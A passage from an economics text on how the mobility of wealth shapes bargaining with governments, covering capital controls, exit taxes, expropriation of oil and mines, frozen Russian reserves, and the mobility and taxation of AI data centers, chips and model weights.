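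After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze the property of many rich Russians. If foreign havens had been the main reason these owners didn't demand better institutions, losing them should have made the owners more demanding. But few owners have objected in public, even though Russian prosecutors have seized companies worth tens of billions of dollars. The war also made dissent far more dangerous, so this isn't a clean test of Sharafutdinova and Dawisha's argument. Still, it suggests that closing foreign havens is not enough to make owners speak up.

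### What the ruler loses

People who can leave restrain a ruler when they would take something he needs with them and would rather come back. The merchants Bates and Lien describe met both conditions. An official who plans to retire to a house in London cares about Moscow's courts only until he goes, and a ruler who lives on oil revenue may not need him. Such a ruler may even be glad to see critics leave.

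This also limits how much a government is restrained when everyone can leave. In Silve and Verdier's model, the elite keeps taxes low in that case because it lives on what others produce at home. Tajikistan's elite depends much less on that production. Hundreds of thousands of ordinary Tajiks work in Russia, and the money they send home supports their families and supplies the country with foreign currency. The government doesn't have to employ or police them, as it would if they stayed, and the aluminum smelter remains in the country.

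## How do governments stop wealth from leaving, or seize it?

British residents who traveled abroad in the late 1960s could take only £50 in foreign currency with them. In October 1979 the government abolished exchange controls, and travelers could take as much as they liked. The change made bank deposits more mobile without altering them in any other way. The mobility of wealth, including σ, depends partly on the law, so a government that dislikes bargaining with owners can try to make it harder to move wealth abroad.

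### Capital controls

Controls mostly work through banks, because nearly every large transfer passes through one. A government may order exporters to sell their foreign earnings to the central bank, or limit how much foreign currency residents can buy. China's limit is $50,000 per person a year. Some governments discourage inflows of money that is likely to leave again soon. In the 1990s Chile made many foreign lenders and investors leave up to 30 percent of their money at the central bank for a year without interest. With a 30 percent deposit and an interest rate of 5 percent, this would cost an investor who stayed for one year about 2 percent of the money they could use, but one who stayed for ten years only about 0.2 percent a year.

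Owners get around controls by disguising their transfers. An importer can agree to pay 120 for a machine worth 100, and the foreign supplier puts the other 20 in the importer's account abroad. Chinese families pool their relatives' quotas. When Argentina limited cash withdrawals in December 2001, depositors could still use their deposits to buy shares in Argentine companies that also traded in New York. They then sold the shares there for dollars. This was legal, but they paid a large premium.

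Evasion usually costs something, and the cost works like a higher σ. If it takes a share *c* of the money an owner moves, the highest tax at which the owner stays is

1 − (1 − σ)(1 − *c*)

In the illustration of Boix's model with mobile wealth, where σ was 0.2, voters can raise the tax from 20 to 32 percent if evading controls costs 15 percent. Each poor person then gets 0.54 instead of 0.50, and the rich still prefer elections to repression. But if evasion costs more than about 23 percent, the tax rises above the 39 percent that the rich will tolerate, and they choose repression. Controls that are easier to evade can therefore help the poor more than stricter ones, at least if the rich know about the controls before they decide whether to hold elections.

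Research on whether capital controls work is mixed. Nicolas Magud, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff (2011) reviewed more than thirty studies and found that controls on inflows tend to shift foreign money toward longer-term investment, but don't clearly reduce the total. They found little evidence that controls on outflows work, except in Malaysia. Christian Saborowski and three colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (2014) studied 37 emerging economies between 1995 and 2010. They found that tighter controls on outflows reduced net outflows in countries with sound economies, good institutions or extensive controls already in place. They failed elsewhere, mainly because foreigners stopped bringing money in. Controls therefore often fail in the countries that most need to keep money at home.

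Malaysia imposed capital controls in September 1998, during the Asian financial crisis. Foreigners who sold Malaysian shares had to keep the proceeds in the country for a year. Ethan Kaplan and Dani Rodrik (2001) found that Malaysia recovered faster than South Korea and Thailand had after they turned to the IMF. But those countries had sought help about a year earlier, when the crisis was getting worse, and by September 1998 the whole region was close to recovery. Investors had also already moved much of the money they wanted to take out of Malaysia. Simon Johnson and Todd Mitton (2003) found that share prices rose most in September 1998 for companies with ties to the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad. Owners with political connections may therefore favor controls, and so may the capitalists Shadmehr describes, who endanger one another by leaving.

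Controls also let governments take wealth without an obvious tax. After the Second World War, savers in many rich countries couldn't easily invest abroad, so their governments could borrow from them at interest rates below inflation. Reinhart and Belen Sbrancia (2015) estimated that this saved the governments of twelve countries between 1 and 5 percent of national income a year from 1945 to 1980. These were mostly democracies, and their savers lost more this way than they would have to many wealth taxes. I think this is the best evidence that controls can work for decades, although it helped that most other countries had controls too, which left fewer places for the money to go.

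### Taxing the departure

An exit tax lets owners leave but taxes them when they do, usually on gains they have not yet collected. A founder whose shares have risen by 100 million kroner owes no tax on the gain until she sells, so without an exit tax she could move to a country that doesn't tax such gains and sell there.

Norway used to cancel its exit tax on shares if the owner waited five years after leaving to sell them. It ended that exemption in 2022, as wealthy residents were moving to Switzerland, and tightened the rules again for anyone leaving from March 20, 2024. The rate is 37.84 percent, the same as for residents who sell shares, and the first 3 million kroner of gains (about $300,000) are exempt. A founder with gains of 100 million kroner would owe 36.7 million. She can pay at once, in interest-free installments over twelve years, or in full with interest at the end of the twelve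 years. If she moves back before then and still owns the shares, she owes no exit tax.

The government announced the 2024 change on the day it took effect, so nobody could leave in time to avoid it. The founder still has a reason to go, because the exit tax is roughly what she would have owed on a sale anyway, and moving frees her from a wealth tax of around 1 million kroner a year. The exit tax is hardest on owners who can't easily sell, such as the founder of a company that is worth a lot on paper but makes no profit. Courts also limit exit taxes. In 2004 the European Union's highest court ruled against a French exit tax that fell due on departure, because it discouraged people from moving within the Union.

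A worse danger is that a later government will use these controls against people it persecutes, as happened in Germany. In December 1931, Heinrich Brüning's government introduced a "Reich flight tax" to stop capital flight during a banking crisis. The tax took a quarter of the wealth of emigrants who owned more than 200,000 marks. The Nazis lowered the threshold to 50,000 marks in 1934 and collected the tax from Jews they were driving out of the country. Exchange controls then took most of what the emigrants had left. The people who most needed to get their wealth out had lost the ability to do so before the Nazis came to power.

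### The obsolescing bargain

Governments don't need an exit tax to keep a copper mine in the country, because its owner can't move it. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described what he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company builds a mine, it can go elsewhere, so the government offers good terms. Once the company has built it, the government can demand more.

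A mine might cost 100 to build and then earn 30 a year for ten years, after running costs. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the company must keep about 13 a year to recover its investment, so before construction the government can ask for at most 17 a year. Once the mine is built, the company can't recover the 100 by closing it, so it will keep operating for any income above zero, and the government can take nearly all of the 30.

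Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, developed Chile's largest copper mines early in the twentieth century. Chile raised the companies' taxes over several decades, bought majority stakes in the mines in the late 1960s and nationalized them in 1971. It then deducted past "excess profits" from the compensation, which reduced it to zero for the biggest mines.

It is less clear whether factories have the same problem. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, cite research on Mexico's car industry, where local businesses came to depend on the foreign manufacturers and lobbied for them. The manufacturers' bargaining power may have grown after they invested.

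### Why a government might leave the mine alone

Vernon's argument seems to prove too much. If governments always gained by seizing what companies had built, no company would build anything. Thomas and Worrall explain why some do. In their model, a company decides each year how much to invest, and the government then decides whether to accept an agreed share of the output or take all of it. If it takes everything, the company never invests there again. The government honors the deal as long as

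*G* + β*V* ≥ *Y*

*Y* is this year's output, *G* is the government's agreed share of it, and *V* is the value, as of next year, of all payments the government expects from then on. β is what a dollar next year is worth to the government today. No court enforces the agreement, so the government keeps its word only because it wants the future payments.

Thomas and Worrall give an example in which good and bad years are equally likely. An investment of *I* produces 4√*I* in a good year and nothing in a bad one. The most profitable investment is 1, which produces 4 half the time, for an average profit of 1. If the government gets all of that profit, it won't seize the company's output as long as β, its discount factor (how much it values future income relative to present income), is at least two-thirds. If it gets only half, β has to be at least six-sevenths. A company that keeps more of the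 profit is therefore at greater risk of seizure, because the government has less to lose by ending the relationship.

The company can do better by starting small and putting off its payments. The table shows the example for a β of 0.9, when the company can choose the terms.

| Good years so far | Investment | Output if the next year is good | Government's share of that output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 2.17 | 0 |
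| 1 | 0.44 | 2.65 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 3.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 3.95 | 0.68 |
| 4 or more | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.73 |

The government gets nothing from the first three good years, but the promised payments get closer with each one. It therefore has more to lose by seizing the output, and the company can safely invest more. Thomas and Worrall think this may be why poor countries so often give foreign investors tax holidays. The government's share rises over time, as Vernon observed, but here both sides planned the increase.

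An impatient government breaks the agreement. Suppose a new president, who may not stay in office long, values next year's dollar at 80 cents instead of 90. After four good years, keeping the agreement is worth about 2.2 to him, while seizing the output is worth 4. If the company had known such a president was coming, it would have invested less.

An unexpected windfall has the same effect. If the price doubles and the output is worth 8, promises worth 4 won't stop the government from seizing it. This can happen because real contracts can't cover everything. It never happens in Thomas and Worrall's model, where the company and the government foresee every possible price and the contract promises the government more after a very good year.

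Their condition also assumes that the government can't run the project by itself. If it can, the right side becomes *Y* + β*W*, where *W* is the value of what it could produce without the company. In *Sovereign Theft*, Tomz and Wright (2008) distinguish between knowledge of how to run a plant, which local workers keep when the company goes, and regular deliveries of parts from a foreign parent, without which a plant is worth much less to whoever seizes it. To guard against seizure, some companies spread production over several countries or choose technology that is hard to operate without them, and others hold back part of the investment. Imperial Oil canceled a tar sands project in Canada in 1981 and later went ahead with it in six stages, to make sure, as one executive put it, that "the incentives are still there".

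Punishment deters a government from seizing property only while more punishment can follow. In 1963 the United States cut off aid to Sri Lanka for nationalizing some American oil companies' facilities without paying for them. Having already lost the aid, Sri Lanka nationalized almost all of the companies' remaining facilities.

### When governments seize oil

Oil is a good industry for testing these ideas because wells are expensive and fixed in place, and the oil price is public. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied nationalizations around the world between 1960 and 2006. An earlier version, which they summarized for VoxEU, covered 73 nationalizations up to 2002. They tested whether governments were more likely to nationalize when the oil price was above its long-term trend, and when limits on rulers were weak or the country was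 less democratic.

High oil prices and weak constraints on rulers both made nationalization more likely. The results held in comparisons of each country only with itself at other times, so they don't just reflect lasting differences between, say, Norway and Libya. Most of the nationalizations happened in the 1970s, when prices were high. They nearly stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and resumed in the 2000s. In 2007 ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips gave up multibillion-dollar investments in Venezuela. Mahdavi (2014) used different data, which recorded when countries set up national oil companies, and also found that they tended to do so when prices were high and rulers faced few constraints.

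A government could respond to a high price by taxing the windfall and leaving the more efficient foreign company in charge, so it is not obvious why a high price should lead to a seizure. Guriev and colleagues answer that the government would be both a party to any such tax agreement and the one enforcing it. That explains why companies can't rely on a promise of moderate taxes, but it explains less well why a government would take over the wells when it could tax away nearly all the profit.

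The evidence on prices is also weaker than the count of 73 cases suggests. The oil price is the same for every country in a given year, so the 1970s are closer to one long boom than to many independent cases. In the same decade, former colonies were claiming control of their resources and governments were copying one another, which could also explain the seizures. Tomz and Wright, who looked at seizures in all industries from 1929 to 2004, also found a peak in the 1970s, but it began before commodity prices soared. The finding about institutions is easier to trust because institutions changed at different times in different countries.

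Tomz and Wright show that, in theory, when leaders seize property depends on how much they fear hard times. A leader who can't bear a further fall in spending will seize property when output is low, while one who is relaxed about risk will wait for a boom, when there is more to take.

Oil companies seem to behave as Thomas and Worrall would expect. FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* reports a study of 3,494 oil and gas sites belonging to seven major companies. In countries with weak limits on their rulers, the companies invested, produced and paid taxes about two years later than elsewhere. This delay was absent in the early 1960s, when companies could still count on British, French or American forces to deter a seizure, and appeared after 1968, as that protection faded. The timing makes geology an unlikely explanation, but companies that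 feared seizure might have moved slowly even without an unspoken deal.

Seizures were less common than the famous cases suggest, even at their peak. According to Stephen Kobrin's figures, cited by Thomas and Worrall, 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. These firms held 4.4 percent of the foreign investment in those countries.

### Wealth in somebody else's country

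Moving money abroad takes it out of one government's reach but puts it within another's. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half of the total. The bank had kept those reserves in euros, dollars and other currencies because they were easy to move and spend. It kept control of the gold in its own vaults, which is heavy and hard to sell.

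About €210 billion of the frozen money is in the European Union, according to Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026). Most of it is at Euroclear, a company in Belgium that holds securities for banks and governments. Until late 2025 the freeze was part of the EU's sanctions, which all 27 governments had to agree to renew every six months, so any one of them could have released the money by refusing.

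The European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) ended that arrangement in December 2025. It prohibits any transfer of the Russian central bank's assets until Russia stops the war, pays Ukraine reparations and no longer seriously endangers Europe's economy. EU governments adopted it by majority vote as an emergency economic measure. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the money would stay frozen even if the sanctions ended.

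Under the EU regulation, Russia's central bank still owns its claims on Euroclear, but it doesn't own the cash that builds up there as its bonds mature. The same is true of any bank deposit, where the depositor owns a claim on the bank rather than the money itself. Since 2024, the EU has used this distinction to take most of the profit Euroclear earns by investing the cash and spend it on Ukraine.

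Russia's central bank has asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation freezing its assets, arguing that it violates property rights and sovereign immunity and needed a unanimous vote (O'Kane, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026). Some European lawyers partly agree. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the EU used economic powers for what was really foreign policy. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the central bank nearly €200 billion. The EU responded in July by restricting recognition of such rulings, and the central bank is challenging those restrictions too, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

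The EU has still not confiscated the frozen Russian money itself. In late 2025 governments considered using it to fund Ukraine, but Belgium feared it would have to pay if something went wrong, and they agreed on an ordinary loan of €90 billion instead. In August 2026 The Brussels Times (2026) quoted a senior official who saw no appetite to reopen the question, although four countries tried to that same week. In November the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that bringing the assets into talks on the next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*).

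Thomas and Worrall's condition helps explain why Europe froze Russia's reserves without confiscating them. Europe hardly needs new deposits from Russia's central bank, but it does want them from China's and Saudi Arabia's, which are watching how it treats Russia. Central banks have bought unusually large amounts of gold since 2022, which suggests that the freeze alone alarmed some of them, though inflation and a rising gold price were also reasons to buy. Russia can also retaliate against European companies, which still own factories there that they can't sell freely. It has already seized some of these factories.

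### Three questions about any asset

A government can seize an asset more safely if the owner can't move it in time, someone else can run it, and the government doesn't need the owner or similar investors to invest again.

| Asset | Can the owner move it in time? | Can it run without the owner? | Does the government need more investment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working oil field with trained local staff | No | Yes | Not for some years |
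| Car factory that depends on its parent's parts and designs | No | Badly | Yes, for each new model |
| Drug company's research group | Slowly, as people leave | No | Yes |
| Bank deposit at home | Yes, until the government closes the banks | Yes | Yes, from all depositors |
| Russian reserves in Belgium | Not since 2022 | Yes | Not from Russia, but from other central banks |

A single obstacle to seizure can be enough to protect an owner. A car factory can't move, but a government that seized it would soon be making outdated cars. An oil field has no such protection, so its owners have to worry about seizure whenever the price of oil rises.

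An asset's exposure to seizure can change even when the asset itself does not. Training local engineers makes an oil field easier to run without the company, while a government that has just discovered a second field needs the company more. Owners also tend to learn that an asset is exposed only when it is too late to move it. Russia could move its reserves in Western countries until the day in 2022 when those countries froze them.

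The questions apply only to a government that weighs what it would lose, and some governments don't. Fidel Castro promised in 1960 to take from American companies until "not even the nails of their shoes are left". The questions also leave out the threat of force. In the early 1960s, many oil fields were safe from seizure mainly because their owners' home governments might have sent troops.

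## Can wealth made of computing power leave?

A company that trains and sells AI models owns wealth that ranges from very easy to very hard to move. The trained model is a file that an employee could send to another continent in an hour, but the data center that runs it may depend on a power line that took years to get. The table breaks such a business into parts and assesses each by reasoning, since nobody has measured σ for any of them.

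| Part | Who could move it | How fast | What the owner would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power connection | Nobody | Never | Nearly everything |
| Chips | Their owner, if export rules allow it | Weeks or months | Shipping costs, some damage, and earnings while the chips are idle |
| Model weights | Anyone with a copy | Minutes or hours | Almost nothing |
| Staff | Each employee | Months | The people who refuse to go |
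| Customers | Nobody, but the company can serve them from abroad | At once | Sales in any country that blocks the service |
| Shares | The shareholder | Minutes if the company is public, perhaps months if it is private | Little, if others aren't selling too |

Energy can matter more than people in deciding where to build data centers, the fixed part of this wealth. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay on inequality in a fully automated economy, points out that American companies are building data centers in the Gulf states because of the oil there, not the local workforce. The researchers who design the models are harder to relocate, for the reasons Iversen and Soskice gave about firms that depend on clusters of skilled people.

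Model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, don't fit the definition of σ well. Under that definition, an asset is in one country or another, but weights can be in both. If a government seizes a server with the weights on it, the owner can keep selling the model from a copy elsewhere, but loses exclusivity because the government can now run the model too. That loss could be large while the model is far ahead of its rivals, but small a year later, when newer models have overtaken it. Weights earn nothing without chips to run them, so an owner who gets only the file out of the country has to rent or buy computing power abroad.

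US export law now restricts AI model weights less than it restricts chips. In January 2025 the government created a control on exports of some model weights, but soon said it would not enforce it. A new rule formally removed the control in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Some AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have rented much of their computing power from cloud companies. These AI companies have little fixed wealth of their own, while the cloud companies have a great deal. A government could tax the two groups separately, as with the bankers and landowners in the earlier illustration of Boix's model, and the AI companies might do little to help the cloud companies resist.

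Shares in AI companies are less mobile than most shares because many are in private companies, and holders can't sell them on an exchange. Trammell and Patel report that the proportion of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. They advise investors who fear a tax in one country to favor businesses whose capital can move, especially if the investors' own stakes are hard to sell.

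### How a data center ages

The data center in this example is hypothetical. Its owner invests 100, spending 60 on chips that would keep 80 percent of their value if she moved them and 40 on a site that would be worth nothing elsewhere. The 80 percent is a guess, but the split between chips and site is realistic. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a data center using a gigawatt of power would cost $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's equipment.

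| | When new | About four years later |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the chips | 60 | 15 |
| Value of the site | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 55 |
| Value the owner could save by moving | 48 | 12 |
| σ | 0.52 | 0.78 |

The chips fall from 60 to about 15 in four years if they lose 30 percent of their value a year, a figure Trammell and Patel take from a 2020 study. The study is old for such a fast-changing market, and used chips hold their value longer when new ones are scarce. But in 2025 Amazon was writing off some of its servers over five years and Meta most of its servers over five and a half. Those accounting schedules imply a similar decline, to 12 or 16 after four years.

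So far this looks like Vernon's obsolescing bargain. If earnings are proportional to value and other countries charge no tax, the owner would stay under a tax of up to 52 percent at first and up to 78 percent later.

The government's advantage doesn't last, though, because the owner soon has to decide whether to buy new chips, and money she hasn't spent is as mobile as any bank deposit. Suppose new chips cost 60 again and, together with the old site, would earn 100 in today's money. In an untaxed country she would also have to pay for a site, so she would spend 100 to earn 100. At home she would spend only 60, so she will renew the chips as long as the tax leaves her at least 60. The highest tax she will accept therefore drops from 78 percent to 40 percent.

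She also doesn't need to trust the government as much as a mine owner does. If it breaks its word and raises the tax the day after the new chips arrive, she can move them elsewhere and save 48 of the 60.

Trammell and Patel make a similar argument about capital in general. Equipment seldom moves, but most of it wears out within a decade or two, so an owner can get nearly the same result by sending new investment elsewhere. In their example, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she invests all her earnings in the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, she has twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about a decade. Their example leaves out depreciation. If her equipment also loses 30 percent of its value a year and she replaces it in the low-tax country, she reaches the same ratio in one year without moving any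 existing chips.

### What a seizure would bring in

A government that seizes a data center gets chips that are already losing their value. Suppose nobody will sell the government new ones, so earnings fall 30 percent a year, and the government values next year's dollar at 95 cents. Seizure is then worth about three times the data center's current yearly earnings. If the owner stays and keeps renewing the chips, earnings hold steady, and a 20 percent tax is worth four times current yearly earnings. Any tax rate above about 15 percent is worth more to the government than seizure. With a copper mine that would earn the same amount indefinitely under either owner, no tax below 100 percent would be worth as much as seizure.

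This is the condition from Thomas and Worrall's model, and as before, it fails if the government is impatient. A government that values next year's dollar at 50 cents would seize the data center unless it could tax the center at more than about 77 percent. A government at war might be that impatient. So might one that wanted the chips only long enough to train a single model, since it would still have the model's weights after the chips wore out.

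The argument also depends on suppliers refusing to sell to the government afterwards. This is plausible for advanced AI chips, because Nvidia designs most of those in use outside China and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them. A government has less to fear if it has its own chip industry or can buy chips through intermediaries at a higher price.

### Control from another country

The same dependence on a few suppliers lets the US government influence data centers abroad. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. The US export control agency concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

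Rented computing power, like the Russian central bank's claims on Euroclear, is easy to move only while somebody else cooperates. A company that rents it owns no building and can sign with a data center in another country when its contract ends, but it also owns nothing that will keep working if the supplier cuts off service.

In November 2026 the US government began to restrict this kind of renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the data center will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across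 linked data centers. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, would reach that total, while a large AI data center may hold a hundred thousand chips.

The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data center in Norway buys chips to serve European hospitals and later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a license at that point. Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would apply to future purchases, not to chips the data centers already have, but a business whose chips lose three-quarters of their value in four years has to take them seriously. The Commerce Department also says it may penalize countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them or limiting their access to chips.

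Who owns the company matters as much as where the chips are. The rule adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with an American parent if the seller reports certain details. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) reports that, under guidance from May 2026, a company with a Chinese parent needs a license for these chips wherever it is. Such a company would have to move its parent to avoid the requirement, because opening a subsidiary in Singapore wouldn't be enough.

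Export controls can also trap an owner who has no connection with China. In the illustration, the owner could save 48 by moving her chips to the other country, but only if the United States allowed the move. If it refused a license for every place with a suitable site, her σ would rise from 0.52 to 1. The government of the country where the chips are could then tax her more heavily because of a rule made by the United States.

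The rule has gaps. It depends on what suppliers and data centers know about their customers, although it requires them to investigate. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products an online store displays. Under the May guidance, data centers that had received chips without a required license could keep using them until further notice. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the agency's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements can be contested. The rule took effect only on November 19, so there is no evidence yet of how much computing power Chinese companies will lose because of it.

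### Nexperia and Manus

In the bargaining theories, a government that fears losing mobile wealth offers the owners better terms. In 2025 the Dutch government feared losing technology and instead took control of Nexperia, a chipmaker with headquarters in the Netherlands and a Chinese owner, Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, not AI chips, but the case shows what can happen when two governments each control part of a chip company.

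On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act over Nexperia, the first use of the act since 1952. Evertiq's *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China* (2025) reported that the company's chief executive had allegedly tried to transfer assets, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explained that the order let the minister block or reverse decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply, while normal production continued. Separately, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and appointed officials to oversee the company.

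China then restricted exports of chips from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which alarmed European carmakers. The Dutch minister suspended the order on November 19, 2025. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the minister called China's steps to restore the supply "a show of goodwill". According to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*, Nexperia still has to inform the minister of certain transfers.

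Nexperia remained split after the suspension. Before the dispute, a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, had handled about 70 percent of its shipments. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reported that the Chinese business had begun looking for other sources of wafers, the silicon discs that become chips, in late 2025 and that the plant was operating again by September 2026. The court-appointed officials, who say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, are adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the lost supply.

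Courts in China and the Netherlands have also intervened. In August 2026 a Dongguan court ordered a freeze on assets worth about 2.14 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) and on Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). On November 11 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its search for investors. Wingtech says the fines for disobeying could reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

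Wingtech also says the officials proposed letting outside investors take control of everything except the Chinese companies, and calls this expropriation. The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech and say they have made no decision to reduce its stake. Wingtech still owns its shares, so it has not been expropriated in the strict sense. But it has lost control of most of the business outside China, which may matter more to an owner than the shares.

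Nexperia's European and Chinese operations depended on each other, which should have made each less attractive to take over, just as a car factory is less attractive to seize if it needs parts from its parent company. That protection wore off within about a year as both sides found substitutes. An AI company with its researchers in one country and its data centers in another would have similar protection, probably for longer, because advanced AI chips are much harder to replace than the wafers for simple transistors.

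Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, tried to avoid this kind of conflict by moving its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced in December that it would buy the company. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese law on technology exports and investment abroad. The move had made Manus easier for an American company to buy, but the Chinese government still claimed a say in the sale.

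### Data centers in orbit

Trammell and Patel suggest that new technology may let capital operate in international waters or outer space, outside any country's jurisdiction. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, however, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorize and supervise what their companies do in space. A data center in orbit would therefore resemble a ship, which is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies. Its owner could look for a lenient country to register it, as many shipowners do. But the data center would still need launches, ground antennas and paying customers, and a government could interfere with all of these without going near the satellite.

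### Taxing AI capital

Trammell and Patel think that taxing capital will become much more important if AI and robots can eventually do any kind of work. They argue that until now, as capital has accumulated, additional tools have earned their owners less and less, since a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, while wages have risen. Machines that don't need workers would stay useful as they multiplied. Nearly all income would then go to owners of capital, and the richest would pull further ahead because they save more and can invest in private companies that others can't. They conclude that essentially the only way to keep incomes before tax from becoming extremely unequal would be a steeply progressive tax on capital or the income from it, a proposal they take from the economist Thomas Piketty.

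Such a tax would have to be worldwide, because they expect automation to make capital even more mobile. Equipment will probably become outdated faster, so owners will replace it more often and can choose a new country each time. A factory that needs no skilled workers can also go almost anywhere. If that happens, Iversen and Soskice's reason for expecting valuable firms to stay put no longer applies.

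Governments would also find tax havens harder to punish. Today a haven with few people has a small economy, so large countries lose little by threatening it. Trammell and Patel cite the American law that makes foreign banks report Americans' accounts. Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy because banks that refused to comply would have faced a 30 percent tax on payments from the United States. In an automated world, a small population would no longer keep a haven's economy small, and the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others combined. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will help governments monitor one another and make promises they can't break, but they call this hope "tenuous".

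Natural resources are an attractive alternative to tax because they can't leave. Their owners receive only about 5 percent of the world's income, so taxing that income could raise no more than that. The share might rise if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the available land, though Trammell and Patel expect it to stay low for a long time.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that owners can escape even a worldwide tax by saving less. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 percent after tax. If governments take half of the return, savers invest only where capital earns 8 percent before tax. They build fewer machines until scarcity raises the return to that level, and workers with less equipment earn lower wages. Owners still earn 4 percent, so in the long run workers pay the tax. The more easily machines replace workers, the more the tax shrinks the capital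 stock, so the features of AI that worry Trammell and Patel also make their remedy worse.

Albrecht also doubts that workers' share of income will fall to zero. A chip that loses 30 percent of its value a year has to earn about 33 percent a year to satisfy even a patient investor. For capital to grow without limit, returns would have to stay above that level no matter how many chips the world had. If returns fell below it, accumulation would stop, perhaps with owners receiving 70 or 80 percent of all income.

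Albrecht's argument about taxes is weaker for chips because they become obsolete quickly. If owners can deduct depreciation, a 50 percent tax raises what a chip must earn each year from 34 percent of its value (30 for depreciation and 4 for the saver) to 38 percent, an increase of about an eighth. A building that loses 3 percent a year must earn 11 percent instead of 7, an increase of more than half. A worldwide tax on profits should therefore discourage investment in chips much less than in buildings. A tax in a single country may have a larger effect on chips, because customers can rent computing power from abroad and even a small increase in cost may lead them to do so.

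The disagreement is partly about timing. Albrecht is mainly concerned with the decades in which people still earn wages, while Trammell and Patel describe an economy with hardly any wages for a tax to reduce. They accept that the tax would slow growth, and think it would do so more than it would today, because growth would then come mostly from saving. They still favor the tax because it would limit inequality.

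Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, distinguish the normal return on an investment from economic rent. The normal return is what investors need to make the investment worthwhile, including compensation for risk, and economic rent is any profit above that. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, but taxing economic rent doesn't, because the investor would have gone ahead for less. Korinek and Lockwood expect that in an economy that depends less on labor, governments will have more to gain from identifying economic rents, such as those from market dominance, orbital slots or datasets that nobody can reproduce.

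Telling the two apart is hard in practice. A tax only on profit that owners don't reinvest, like the one Przeworski and Wallerstein studied, would leave the normal return untaxed, but only if the government gave relief for losses at the same rate as it taxed gains. A high profit may also be the reward for taking a risk on which most investors lost money.

Korinek and Lockwood's model also leaves out the possibility that a company will move and take its rent along. Suppose a data center costs 100 and its investors need 8 a year. It would earn 20 a year in a country with cheap electricity and 14 in the next best country. In the first country, its rent is the 12 left after investors get their 8. If the other country charges no tax, the first can take only 6 of that before the company prefers to build elsewhere. The other 6 comes from something the company can take with it, such as a better AI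 model. A country can safely tax the advantage from its own electricity, but it needs other countries' cooperation to tax the rest.

Korinek and Lockwood treat a tax on owning computing power as a tax on ordinary capital, because companies can always make more chips. They would use this tax mainly in a later economy where AI systems own much of the capital. For now, they see a better case for taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, but only those sold to final consumers rather than businesses.

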